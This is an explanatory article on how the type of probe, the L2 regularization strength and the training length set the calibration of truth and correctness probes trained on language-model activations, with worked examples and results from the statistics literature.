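# How regularization and probe type set the confidence of truth-probe scores

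## What a truth probe's score is and how its confidence is measured

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely a statement is to be true. A correctness probe uses the same kind of input to estimate how likely the model's own answer to a question is to be right. Researchers train both because a model's activations may carry information that its written output omits or distorts.

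A truth probe's score often shouldn't be treated as a probability, even though it looks like one. This matters if, for example, every answer scored above 0.9 is accepted and the rest are sent to a human. The medical truth probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) ranked correct statements above incorrect ones, but their raw scores differed from the observed frequencies of correct statements by 0.341 on average. Two probes can also rank the same statements in almost the same order while one gives a typical statement 0.6 and the other gives it 0.99. Much of that difference comes from the kind of probe, the penalty on large weights, and the point at which training stops.

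### From a statement to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, called an activation, which contains several thousand numbers in a model of ordinary size. Anyone building a probe must first choose which layer and which token to read the activation from.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose which activations to probe by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced single activations with those recorded when the prompt said Toronto instead, and looked for replacements that shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of activations with this effect was over the end of the statement and its closing full stop. For this model, they chose the full stop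 at layer 15. Activations over the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true.

The training data are statements with known labels. Marks and Tegmark used short, uncontroversial ones built from templates, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false). The researcher runs each statement through the model once and stores one activation and one label, 1 for true and 0 for false. Training the probe is then an ordinary classification problem that doesn't involve the language model. For a correctness probe, the label is whether the model answered correctly, and the input is often a summary of many activations. For example, one version of the probes in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) used activations averaged over all the tokens of a model's reasoning.

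A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation x. The weights form a vector w, and there is a single offset b. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds the offset, which gives the logit:

z = w·x + b

The logistic function then squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability p of 0.5, and logits of 0.2, 1 and 5 give 0.55, 0.73 and 0.993. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so each extra unit multiplies the odds of "true" by about 2.7.

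### Direction and length

The weight vector w can be written as ‖w‖u, where ‖w‖ is its length and u is the vector of length 1 in the same direction. The logit is then ‖w‖(u·x) + b. Since ‖w‖ and b are the same for every statement, only u·x can put one statement above another, so the direction of w determines the ranking. The length determines how far apart the logits are, and therefore how close the scores come to 0 and 1. The probe's sharpness is how close its scores are to 0 and 1, whether or not they are right.

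Take four statements with made-up logits, and multiply w and b by five.

| Statement | Label | Logit | Score | Logit × 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 1.0 | 0.73 | 5.0 | 0.993 |
| B | false | 0.4 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| C | true | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| D | false | −1.0 | 0.27 | −5.0 | 0.007 |

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a random true item scores above a random false one. Of the four true-false pairs here, the true statement scores higher in three, since A scores above both B and D, while C scores above D but below B. AUROC is therefore 3/4 both before and after the multiplication, even though every stated confidence has changed. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example from ovarian cancer. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would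 leave AUROC unchanged, but the model's recommendation would then be against advanced surgery even for the women at highest risk.

### Calibration and its slope

To find out whether a given sharpness is warranted, one has to compare scores with frequencies. A probe is calibrated if, among the statements that receive a score p, a fraction p are true:

P(true | score = p) = p

*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) measures miscalibration at a single score p as Δ_p, which is p minus the actual probability of the label among items with that score. For p above one half, a positive Δ_p means that the classifier is overconfident and a negative one that it is underconfident. If 80 of 100 statements scored 0.9 are true, Δ_p is +0.10. If 97 are true, it is −0.07. The signs swap below one half. If a fifth of the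 statements scored 0.1 are true, Δ_p is −0.10, and the probe is overconfident that the statements are false.

The calibration slope condenses this into one number for the whole range. One takes held-out statements and fits a second, tiny logistic regression whose only input is the probe's logit:

ln( P(true) / P(false) ) = α + βz

Here β is the slope, the factor by which the logits must be multiplied to match the frequencies. A slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1, the scores are too extreme, and above 1, they are not extreme enough. If 73% of the statements with logit 5 are true, and 27% of those with logit −5, then β is 0.2, because a frequency of 73% corresponds to a logit of 1. The probe's weight vector w is then five times too long. Multiplying all of any probe's logits by five divides its slope by five, so the slope is a natural measure of the effect of anything that lengthens or shortens w.

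Medical statisticians have used it for years. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model of coronary artery disease which, on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, had an AUROC of 0.69 and a slope of 0.63. A slope of 0.63 on its own turns a stated 0.9 into about 0.80. (The same model also overestimated risk across the board, which is a separate fault.)

The slope β cannot detect that separate fault. Adding 1 to every logit leaves β unchanged but raises a score of 0.5 to 0.73, so the intercept is needed to detect the shift. In *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, Stevens and Poppe reviewed 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration, an interpretation they dispute. Even when the slope and intercept are both good, scores can be too high in one part of the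 range and too low in another. A plot of observed frequency against score would show this, but it needs more data. The 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without, and accepts the intercept and slope alone for smaller sets.

Platt scaling recalibrates a probe by passing its new logits through the fitted α and β. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a multi-class version of this step to all its truth probes before treating any score as a probability. Calibration is only a relation between scores and labels, and the paper cautions that a calibrated score need not equal a degree of belief inside the language model.

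### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers mostly report the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the N scored statements into bins by score, takes the gap between the fraction true and the mean score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its n_b statements:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | fraction true in b − mean score in b |

Suppose 60 of 100 statements fall in a bin with mean score 0.9, and 48 of them (80%) are true. The other 40 fall in a bin with mean score 0.3, and 12 of them (30%) are true. ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

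If all 60 statements in the upper bin are true instead, the gap is again 0.10 and ECE is again 0.06. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it doesn't distinguish this underconfident probe from the first, overconfident one. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by splitting the error into two parts that add up to the total. One part averages the gaps where the favoured class is less likely than the score implies, and the other averages the gaps where it is more likely. Few papers on probes report such a split, so readers usually need a slope or a calibration plot alongside ECE to tell whether w is too long or too short.

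Small test sets inflate ECE. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) also traces this to the absolute value, because chance shifts the observed fraction in a finite sample slightly away from the true one, and shifts in either direction count as positive. If a perfectly calibrated probe scores ten statements in a bin at 0.7, exactly seven will be true only about 27% of the time, and the average gap between the observed fraction and 0.7 will be 0.11 by chance alone. With a thousand statements in the bin, the average gap would be about 0.01. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 items and 15 bins in each run, and the binned measure (in a squared version) systematically showed large errors. For a miscalibrated model, the bias can also be downward, since errors within a wide bin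 can cancel. On the test sets of a few hundred statements common in probing work, a difference of 0.02 in ECE between two probes may well be noise.

A low ECE is not evidence that a probe has learned anything. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) points out that a model that returns the base rate for every item is calibrated by definition. On a balanced set, a probe that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. More generally, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing all of a predictor's outputs with their average never increases the error measured by ECE or the other calibration measures in use before theirs.

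*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an example of the opposite case, in which a probe scores every false statement 0.5 − ε and every true one 0.5 + ε, with ε tiny. The probe ranks the statements perfectly, but its ECE is almost 0.5. In the terms used above, its direction is faultless and its length is very small. The ECE in this example also depends heavily on the choice of bins. Ten bins of equal width have an edge at 0.5, which separates the two groups. With fifteen, both groups fall into the middle bin, where on a balanced set the mean score and the fraction true are both 0.5, so the ECE drops to 0.

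### Brier score and log loss

Two other measures avoid bins by charging each statement for the distance between its score p and its label y:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

For the four statements in the table, the original scores give a Brier score of 0.176 and a log loss of 0.534. After the multiplication by five, these rise to 0.212 and 0.613. The losses on statements A, C and D fell, but the score for B, the false statement that outranks a true one, rose from 0.60 to 0.88, which raised its log loss from 0.91 to 2.13. Scoring every statement 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693.

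Both measures are what statisticians call strictly proper: on average, only the correct probabilities achieve the best value. ECE lacks this property. The price is that a proper score mixes calibration with ranking. For the Brier score the mixture separates cleanly. Let C be the true frequency at a given score; then

expected Brier score = E[(p − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)]

The first term is calibration error, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even after perfect recalibration. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor changes p but leaves each statement's C unchanged, so the second term doesn't change. If two probes differ only by such a factor, the expected difference in their Brier scores is therefore entirely due to calibration. If their directions also differ, one probe may have a lower Brier score only because it ranks statements better.

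Log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. A false statement with logit 5 has a log loss of 5.0, and one with logit 50 has a log loss of 50, while the Brier score is at most 1. A few mistakes can therefore dominate the log loss of a very sharp probe. The Brier score's baseline depends on the mix of labels. Always predicting the base rate gives a score of 0.25 when half the statements are true and 0.16 when a fifth are, so Brier scores are not directly comparable between test sets with different shares of true statements.

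### Four kinds of probe

Logistic regression picks the w and b that minimise log loss on the training set, usually with an added L2 penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², which favours shorter weight vectors. The length of w therefore depends on the data, λ and when training stops.

A mass-mean probe involves no optimisation. Its w is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones, so the length of w is the distance between the two means. Linear discriminant analysis starts from the same difference and corrects it for how activations vary within each class, which changes both the direction and the length of w.

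A small neural network, or multilayer perceptron, puts one or more layers of nonlinear units between the activation and the logit. It has no single w, and its sharpness depends on the weights of all its layers. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used both such a network and a single-layer linear version, with the same layer selection and optimisation procedure. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tried two-layer networks as correctness probes and found that they performed no differently from linear ones.

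## Logistic regression without a penalty on separable activations

With λ = 0, logistic regression minimises only the log loss on the training statements. If a hyperplane separates the true training statements from the false ones, this loss has no minimum, because lengthening a separating weight vector always lowers it. The probe's scores then move towards 0 and 1 for as long as training continues, whether or not its accuracy on new statements justifies that confidence.

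### Why the loss has no minimum

Let z be the logit of a statement, and let s be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The signed logit m = s·z is positive when the statement lies on the correct side of the hyperplane, and the log loss on that statement is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

If w and b separate the training set, every m is positive. Doubling w and b doubles every m, so the loss on every statement falls. A statement with m = 1 has a loss of 0.313, which drops to 0.127 at m = 2 and to 0.00005 at m = 10. The loss is above 0 for every finite m, so some longer weight vector always has a lower loss.

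Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent with a small enough step drives the loss to 0 on separable data, while the length of w and the signed logit of every training statement grow without limit. Gradient descent repeatedly changes w a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and it can stop only where the gradient is zero. No such point exists on separable data, because moving w in the direction of any separating vector raises every signed logit and so lowers the loss.

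The weights can grow without limit even when the classes aren't perfectly separable. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) cites a theorem of Albert and Anderson that the loss has a minimum at finite weights only if the classes overlap, meaning that every hyperplane leaves at least one statement strictly on the wrong side. Suppose the activations were single numbers, with false statements at −1 and 0 and true ones at 0 and 1. No weight can distinguish the two statements at 0, but a larger weight always lowers the loss on the other two, so the weight keeps growing.

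A linear program can test before training whether any finite weights minimize the unpenalized loss. It looks for weights between −1 and 1 that maximize the sum of the signed logits while keeping each one at or above 0. If the sum can exceed 0, no finite weights minimize the loss.

### When activations are separable

Whether activations are separable depends mostly on the number of dimensions per training statement. Suppose there are n activations with d numbers each, where n is at most d and no activation is a linear combination of the others. Then the equations w·x = s, one for each statement, have an exact solution w for any choice of signs s, and this w separates the classes. With an offset b, the classes are separable up to n = d + 1 if the points are in general position, meaning that they have no exact alignments such as three points on one line in a plane. Even random labels can be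 separated under these conditions, so a training accuracy of 100% is not evidence that the activations contain anything about truth.

With more than d + 1 statements, some labellings cannot be separated by a hyperplane, but at first only a few. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the chance that a hyperplane separates a random labelling of n points in general position. It equals the chance of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For four points in a plane this is 7/8, or 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings give one label to one diagonal pair of corners and the other label to the other pair. In 1,000 dimensions, the chance is about 99% for 1,900 points and about 2% for 2,100. The drop is centred around n = 2d and becomes sharper as d grows.

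Cover's labels have nothing to do with the points. Candès and Sur work out what happens when they do, assuming Gaussian activations and labels that follow a logistic model with some true weight vector. As n and d grow with a fixed ratio d/n, they prove that there is a threshold h. Above it, the data are separable with a probability that tends to 1, and below it, with a probability that tends to 0. For equally common classes,

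h = min over t of E[ (tV − Z)₊² ]

Here V is a statement's standardised position along the true direction, with its sign flipped if the statement is false. Z is an independent standard normal variable, and the subscript + replaces negative values with 0. If the labels carry no signal, V is also standard normal. The expectation is then (1 + t²)/2, which is smallest at t = 0, so h = 1/2, as in Cover's result.

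With signal, V is positive more often than negative. A negative t then makes tV − Z mostly negative, which shrinks its positive part and lowers the minimum below 1/2. Geometrically, the true direction already puts most statements on the correct side, so fewer additional dimensions are needed to separate the rest. If the true logits have a variance of 5, which puts about 95% of the true probabilities between 0.011 and 0.989, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.33. As the signal grows without limit, the threshold falls to 0, and in that limit no number of statements prevents separation.

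Unequal classes lower the threshold too. When 90% of the labels belong to one class and the labels are otherwise unrelated to the activations, the threshold is d/n = 0.255. In Candès and Sur's simulations of this case, with 4,000 examples and 50 data sets per setting, every data set was separable when d/n was above 0.28, and none was separable when d/n was below 0.24.

For truth probes, d/n is usually far above all these thresholds. The probes are typically trained on a few hundred to a few thousand statements, while activations have roughly 2,000 to 8,000 dimensions. With 2,000 statements and 4,096 dimensions, d/n is about 2, four times the threshold of 1/2 for meaningless labels. With the same number of dimensions, getting d/n below 1/2 would require more than 8,000 statements, and getting it below 0.33 would require about 12,500.

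Real activations aren't Gaussian, but the result for n up to d + 1 doesn't depend on their distribution. It can still fail if two statements with opposite labels have identical activations. Reducing the activations to a few principal components before training also lowers d, so n may exceed d + 1. Statements built from one template may have activations that differ mainly in a few directions. A separating hyperplane usually still exists, but it may have to separate the labels along directions in which the activations hardly vary, and so pass very close to some activations.

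### How fast the weights grow

A weight vector that grows without limit might still do so too slowly to matter. Soudry and colleagues give the rate. After t steps of gradient descent,

w(t) = v · ln t + ρ(t)

The vector v is the shortest one that gives every training statement a signed logit of at least 1. It is perpendicular to the maximum-margin hyperplane, which is the separating hyperplane farthest from its nearest training activation. That distance is called the margin, and the length of v is 1 divided by the margin. For almost all data sets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded while the first term grows, so the direction of w approaches that of v and the length of w grows like ln t.

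Each training step adds every activation to w, with its sign flipped for false statements, in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), which is close to e^(−m) once m is large. A statement with m = 5 has a weight of about 0.0067, and one with m = 10 has a weight of about 0.000045, roughly 150 times less. As the logits grow, only the statements nearest the hyperplane, known as support vectors, still have a noticeable effect. Their contributions accumulate until the rest of w, including its starting value, is negligible by comparison. In the limit w is therefore a positive combination of support vectors, which is the condition that characterises the maximum-margin solution.

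The same weights explain why m grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, t. For the nearest statements, m rises at a rate proportional to e^(−m), and the solution of dm/dt = c·e^(−m) is m = ln(ct + constant). So each further unit of logit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

Since v gives the nearest training statements a signed logit of exactly 1, w(t) gives them about ln t. A new statement at a fraction k of the margin has a logit of k·ln t, and so a score of t^k / (1 + t^k). Consider a held-out false statement that lies on the "true" side at half the margin:

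| Steps | Signed logit of the nearest training statements | Logit of the held-out false statement | Its score | Its log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.91 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 100,000,000 | 18.4 | 9.2 | 0.9999 | 9.2 |

The table leaves out ρ(t), which multiplies the odds by a bounded factor in the long run. The statement is on the wrong side in every row, so the error rate doesn't change. Between 10,000 and 100 million steps, all the logits double, which halves the calibration slope.

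The harm this does depends on how often the probe is wrong on held-out statements. Once nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, ECE and the Brier score are both close to the held-out error rate. A probe with 98% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.02, which many people would accept, while one with 75% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.25. If the probe made no mistakes on new statements, its extreme scores would be correct. Log loss has no upper limit, and Soudry and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to ln t on any held-out set in which the maximum-margin hyperplane misclassifies at least one item.

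They saw the same pattern when training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images, although their theorem doesn't cover a network whose layers are all trained. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the length of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5 and the validation loss from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that validation error, not validation loss, should determine when to stop training. That is sensible if only the predicted class matters, but the rising loss matters to anyone who wants to read the scores as probabilities, and it is one argument for stopping before convergence.

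The direction takes much longer to settle than the training loss. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance between the direction of w and that of v shrinks only like 1/ln t, so a probe after 10,000 steps may still be some way from the maximum-margin direction. (Marks and Tegmark object that this direction can also be the wrong one for truth, which is part of their case for mass-mean probes.)

### What the theorem assumes, and what Adam changes

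The theorem requires a separable training set, a loss with an exponential tail, such as log loss, and full-batch gradient descent with a fixed step size below a threshold that depends on the data. It also assumes that the classifier has no offset b. Appending a constant 1 to every activation restores the offset, but the limit then minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖², which gives a slightly different hyperplane. In Soudry and colleagues' experiments, momentum made no qualitative difference.

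The step counts apply only to gradient descent. Newton's method divides the slope of the loss by its curvature, and for a loss of e^(−m) the two are equal in size. Each iteration therefore raises the logits of the support vectors by about 1, so ten iterations make as much progress as about 20,000 steps of gradient descent.

Many people train probes with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Under gradient descent, the logits grow only logarithmically because the steps shrink with the gradient. Adam's steps stay about as large as the learning rate even as the gradient shrinks towards zero. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that the training loss falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates so far, so the smallest signed logit must grow at least in proportion to that sum.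 If the learning rate decays like 1/√t, the sum grows like √t. Going from 10,000 to 100 million steps then multiplies the sum by 100, whereas under gradient descent the logits only double.

The choice of optimizer also affects the direction of w. Zhang and colleagues show that Adam tends to the separator with the largest margin for a given size of its largest weight, while gradient descent tends to the one with the largest margin for a given overall length of w. Their proof leaves out ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the divisor for stability (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch). With ε included, the division no longer compensates for shrinking gradients once they are much smaller than ε, and Adam then behaves like gradient descent.

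Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate when this happens. At the switch, the smallest signed logit is roughly ln(1/ε), or 18.4 for the default. The scores of even the nearest training statements are then within about 10⁻⁸ of 0 or 1, so the slow phase begins only when there is hardly any confidence left to gain. (In single precision, a score rounds to exactly 1 at a logit of about 17, and it is safer to compute AUROC from the logits, where such statements aren't tied.)

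Fan and Szepesvári also ran Adam on eight simulated data sets of 64 points in 128 dimensions, about the same ratio of dimensions to examples as 2,000 statements with 4,096-dimensional activations. With the smallest ε they tried, about 83% of the gap to the ordinary maximum margin remained after Adam had started to behave like gradient descent. Their theory assumes full batches and a decaying learning rate, and they leave constant rates to future work. Batch size can also affect the direction. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam reaches the ordinary maximum-margin separator when it uses one example per step. Two unpenalized probes trained on the same statements can therefore differ in direction because of the optimiser, but the loss has no minimum at finite weights whichever optimiser is used.

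### Overconfidence without separability

With enough overlapping data, the loss does have a minimum, but an unpenalized probe can still be overconfident there. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* for Gaussian inputs and labels drawn from a logistic model with a true weight vector w*, so logistic regression has exactly the right form. As n and d grow together at a fixed, small ratio d/n, the amount Δ_p by which a score p exceeds the actual frequency tends to a positive number for every p between 0.5 and 1. By symmetry, scores below 0.5 are too low. For small ratios, the gap is roughly proportional to d/n.

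In classical statistics, where the number of dimensions d stays fixed while the number of examples n grows, Δ_p is about equally likely to be positive or negative. The consistent bias towards overconfidence appears only when d is not negligible compared with n.

Bai and colleagues ran simulations with d = 100, a w* of length 1, and d/n ratios of 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 (10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 400 examples). They fitted five data sets at each ratio and computed the calibration curves exactly, without a test set. Logistic regression was overconfident at all four ratios, increasingly so as the ratio rose, and the theoretical curves nearly matched the simulated averages. The effect is small when there is plenty of data. For a score of 0.9 and 10,000 examples, their approximation for small ratios gives an overconfidence of about 0.013.

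Their formula for the gap shows where the overconfidence comes from. If ŵ is the fitted vector, θ its angle to w*, z the logit of p and Z a standard normal variable, then

Δ_p = p − E[ σ( (‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · z + ‖w*‖ · sin θ · Z ) ]

If the fitted vector is too long, the ratio ‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖ is less than 1, so the true logit is on average less extreme than z. An error in direction has the same effect through cos θ. It also adds the term with Z, the part of the true logit that the probe misses, and averaging the logistic function over this term pulls the frequency further towards 0.5. A probe that points slightly the wrong way would therefore be overconfident even if its weight vector were exactly as long as w*.

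A simulation in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) shows how large the effect can become. It used 4,000 examples with 800 features, a ratio of 0.2, and true logits with a variance of 5. The fitted coefficients were scattered around 1.5 times their true values, which on its own turns a true probability of 0.9 into a score of 0.96. The coefficients were also noisy, with a standard deviation of about 4.75 for features whose true coefficient was 0, compared with 2.66 from the textbook formula. Together, the inflation and the noise make the fitted vector about 1.8 times as long as the true one and rotate it by about 32 degrees. By the formula for Δ_p, only about 70% of the examples scored 0.9 would be positive. Following the old rule of thumb that five or ten examples per feature are enough for logistic regression would not prevent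 this, since this data set has five.

The features in that example are independent of one another, unlike the numbers in an activation. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) extends the theory to Gaussian features with any correlations. The same factor inflates the coefficients, and it depends only on d/n and the variance of the true logits.

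The assumption that the logistic model is exactly right is harder to defend for truth probes, whose labels are facts rather than random draws. Bai and colleagues tested the effect outside their assumptions by fitting multi-class logistic regression to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, with 3,072 features each (0.12 features per image). The classifier was overconfident on the real labels, and more so on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model, for which the assumption holds. They also replaced the logistic function with one built to produce underconfidence, but underconfidence appeared only for scores between 0.5 and 0.51.

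For a probe on 4,096-dimensional activations, a ratio of dimensions to training statements of 0.2 would require about 20,000 statements, and a ratio of 0.01 about 400,000. Probes are usually trained on a few thousand, so the data are normally separable, and only the stopping point of training limits an unpenalized probe's confidence. None of these proofs covers a probe with an L2 penalty. Bai and colleagues note that such a penalty generally reduces the calibration error if it shortens ŵ without turning it too far from w*.

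## How the L2 penalty moves a probe from over- to underconfidence

An L2 penalty gives logistic regression a finite minimum even when the activations are separable. The probe now minimises

J(w, b) = (1/n) Σ ln(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where m is again the signed logit of a training statement. Lengthening a separating w still lowers the log loss, but by less and less, while the penalty grows with the square of the length. At some length the two balance. If λ is very small, the balance lies so far out that the probe is about as overconfident as an unpenalized one. If λ is very large, w is close to zero and every score is close to the share of true statements in the training set. Between these extremes the scores pass from too extreme to not extreme enough.

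### A limit on the length of w

If w and b are both zero, every statement has a score of 0.5 and J equals ln 2. The fitted vector ŵ minimises J, so its J can't be higher than that. Log loss is never negative, so the penalty alone can't exceed ln 2 either:

(λ/2)‖ŵ‖² ≤ ln 2, and therefore ‖ŵ‖ ≤ √(2 ln 2 / λ)

With λ = 0.1 the weight vector ŵ can't be longer than 3.7, and with λ = 0.001 it can't be longer than 37. These limits don't depend on the activations, so they hold for any training set, separable or not, but ŵ is often much shorter.

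The penalty affects the direction of w as well. When λ is very large, all scores are close to the base rate π, and setting the gradient of J to zero gives

ŵ ≈ π(1 − π)(μ_true − μ_false) / λ

where μ_true and μ_false are the mean activations of the two classes. This is the mass-mean direction, with a length that shrinks like 1/λ. As λ approaches 0 on separable data, the direction approaches the maximum-margin one instead. So two probes with different penalties can rank statements differently, and a change in λ is not simply a change in the length of w.

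### Which λ a paper means

In scikit-learn, the Python library that many people use to train probes, logistic regression minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ ln(1 + e^(−m)). Dividing by Cn turns this into J with

λ = 1/(Cn)

The default is C = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.002 for 500 statements and λ = 0.0002 for 5,000. Keeping C fixed while adding data therefore weakens the penalty relative to the average loss.

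Other papers write the penalty differently. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which trains logistic probes on language models' hidden states, uses α‖w‖² with an average loss, so λ = 2α. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains correctness probes on two reasoning models, is harder to convert. Its formula has an average loss and a penalty of (1/C)‖w‖², so the value chosen for Qwen3-14B, C = 0.005, would mean λ = 400. But the solver and settings listed in the paper match scikit-learn's, where C = 0.005 with the paper's 9,987 training samples means λ = 0.02, about 20,000 times smaller.

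Even when λ is defined unambiguously, its effect depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation is multiplied by c, dividing w by c restores the original logits and changes the penalty to (λ/2)‖w‖²/c². Training on the rescaled activations with λ is therefore the same as training on the original ones with λ/c², which is λ/100 if the activations are ten times as large.

Differences of this size can easily arise by accident. Standardising 4,096 features to a variance of 1 gives activations with a typical length of 64, whereas some researchers scale each activation to length 1. Switching between the two changes the effective penalty by a factor of about 4,096. Standardising also stretches some features more than others, which changes how strongly the penalty discourages the probe from using each direction. A large gap in C between two probes doesn't necessarily mean a large gap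 in regularization. For their other model, Ministral-3-8B, Xi and colleagues chose C = 1, which is 200 times the value for Qwen3-14B, and read the activations from a different part of the layer. If those activations were about 14 times smaller than Qwen3-14B's, the two penalties would be equally strong.

### Two training points

The smallest useful example has one true statement at x = 1 and one false statement at x = −1. By symmetry b is 0, both statements have the signed logit w, and J is ln(1 + e^(−w)) + (λ/2)w². Setting its derivative to zero gives

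λw = 1 / (1 + e^w)

The right-hand side is 1 minus the true statement's score, so that score is 1 − λw. When λ = 0, the equation has no solution and the score tends to 1.

Suppose new statements also lie at 1 or −1, equally often, but the sign of x matches the label only 84% of the time. The logit of 84% is 1.66, so the calibration slope is 1.66/w.

| λ | Upper limit on w | Actual w | Score at x = 1 | Calibration slope on new statements |
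|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 34 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 11.8 | 3.36 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 37 | 5.25 | 0.995 | 0.32 |
| 0 | none | grows without limit | tends to 1 | tends to 0 |

Every row with a positive λ has the same 84% accuracy and the same ranking, but only λ = 0.1 gives calibrated scores. One can't identify this value from the training set, because the probe classifies both training statements correctly whatever the penalty. If the sign of x matched the label 97% of the time, λ = 0.01 would give calibrated scores instead. A suitable λ therefore depends on how often the probe is wrong on new statements, which one can estimate only from data the probe wasn't fitted to.

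The table also shows that the limit is loose. As λ shrinks, the limit grows like 1/√λ, but w grows only logarithmically. Once λ is small, each tenfold reduction adds about 2 to the logit. As described above for rescaled activations, moving the points to ±10 while keeping λ = 1 raises the score of the true statement from 0.60 to 0.97, the same as for λ = 0.01 in the table.

### The crossing in high dimensions

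A real probe has thousands of weights and estimates its direction from limited data. Clarté and colleagues analyse this setting with an L2 penalty, using a slightly different data model from Bai and colleagues.

Their inputs are Gaussian with a variance of 1/d in each of d dimensions, and the true weight vector w* has independent standard normal entries, so w*·x has a variance of about 1. The label is the sign of w*·x + τξ, where ξ is standard normal noise. This is a probit model, so the probability of a positive label is Φ(w*·x/τ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A larger τ makes the labels noisier. Even someone who knew w* would misclassify 14.8% of items at τ = 0.5 and 35.2% at τ = 2.

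Letting n and d grow with a fixed ratio, they derive Δ_p, the amount by which a score p exceeds the actual frequency. Let r be the length of ŵ divided by that of w*, let θ be the angle between the two vectors, and let z be the logit of p. Their result can then be written as

Δ_p = p − Φ( z cos θ / (r √(sin²θ + τ²)) )

If r is very large, the argument of Φ is close to 0 and Δ_p is close to p − 0.5, so items scored 0.9 are positive only about half the time. This happens on separable data as the penalty approaches zero. If r is close to 0, Δ_p for scores above one half is close to p − 1, the greatest possible underconfidence. For these scores, Δ_p changes continuously with r, so it equals zero at some intermediate r.

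The formula also gives the calibration error when ŵ has the wrong length. Suppose 90% of the items scored 0.9 are positive at the current length of ŵ. If ŵ were twice as long in the same direction, 74% of the items scored 0.9 would be positive, and if it were half as long, 99.5% would be.

Clarté and colleagues plot Δ_p against λ for five examples per dimension, scores of 0.6 and 0.9, and three noise levels. As λ grows, the classifier goes from overconfident to underconfident, and the λ at which Δ_p is zero depends only slightly on the score. This fits the formula, where the calibrated length is proportional to z/Φ⁻¹(p). That ratio is 1.60 at p = 0.6 and 1.71 at p = 0.9, so nearly the same length calibrates both scores.

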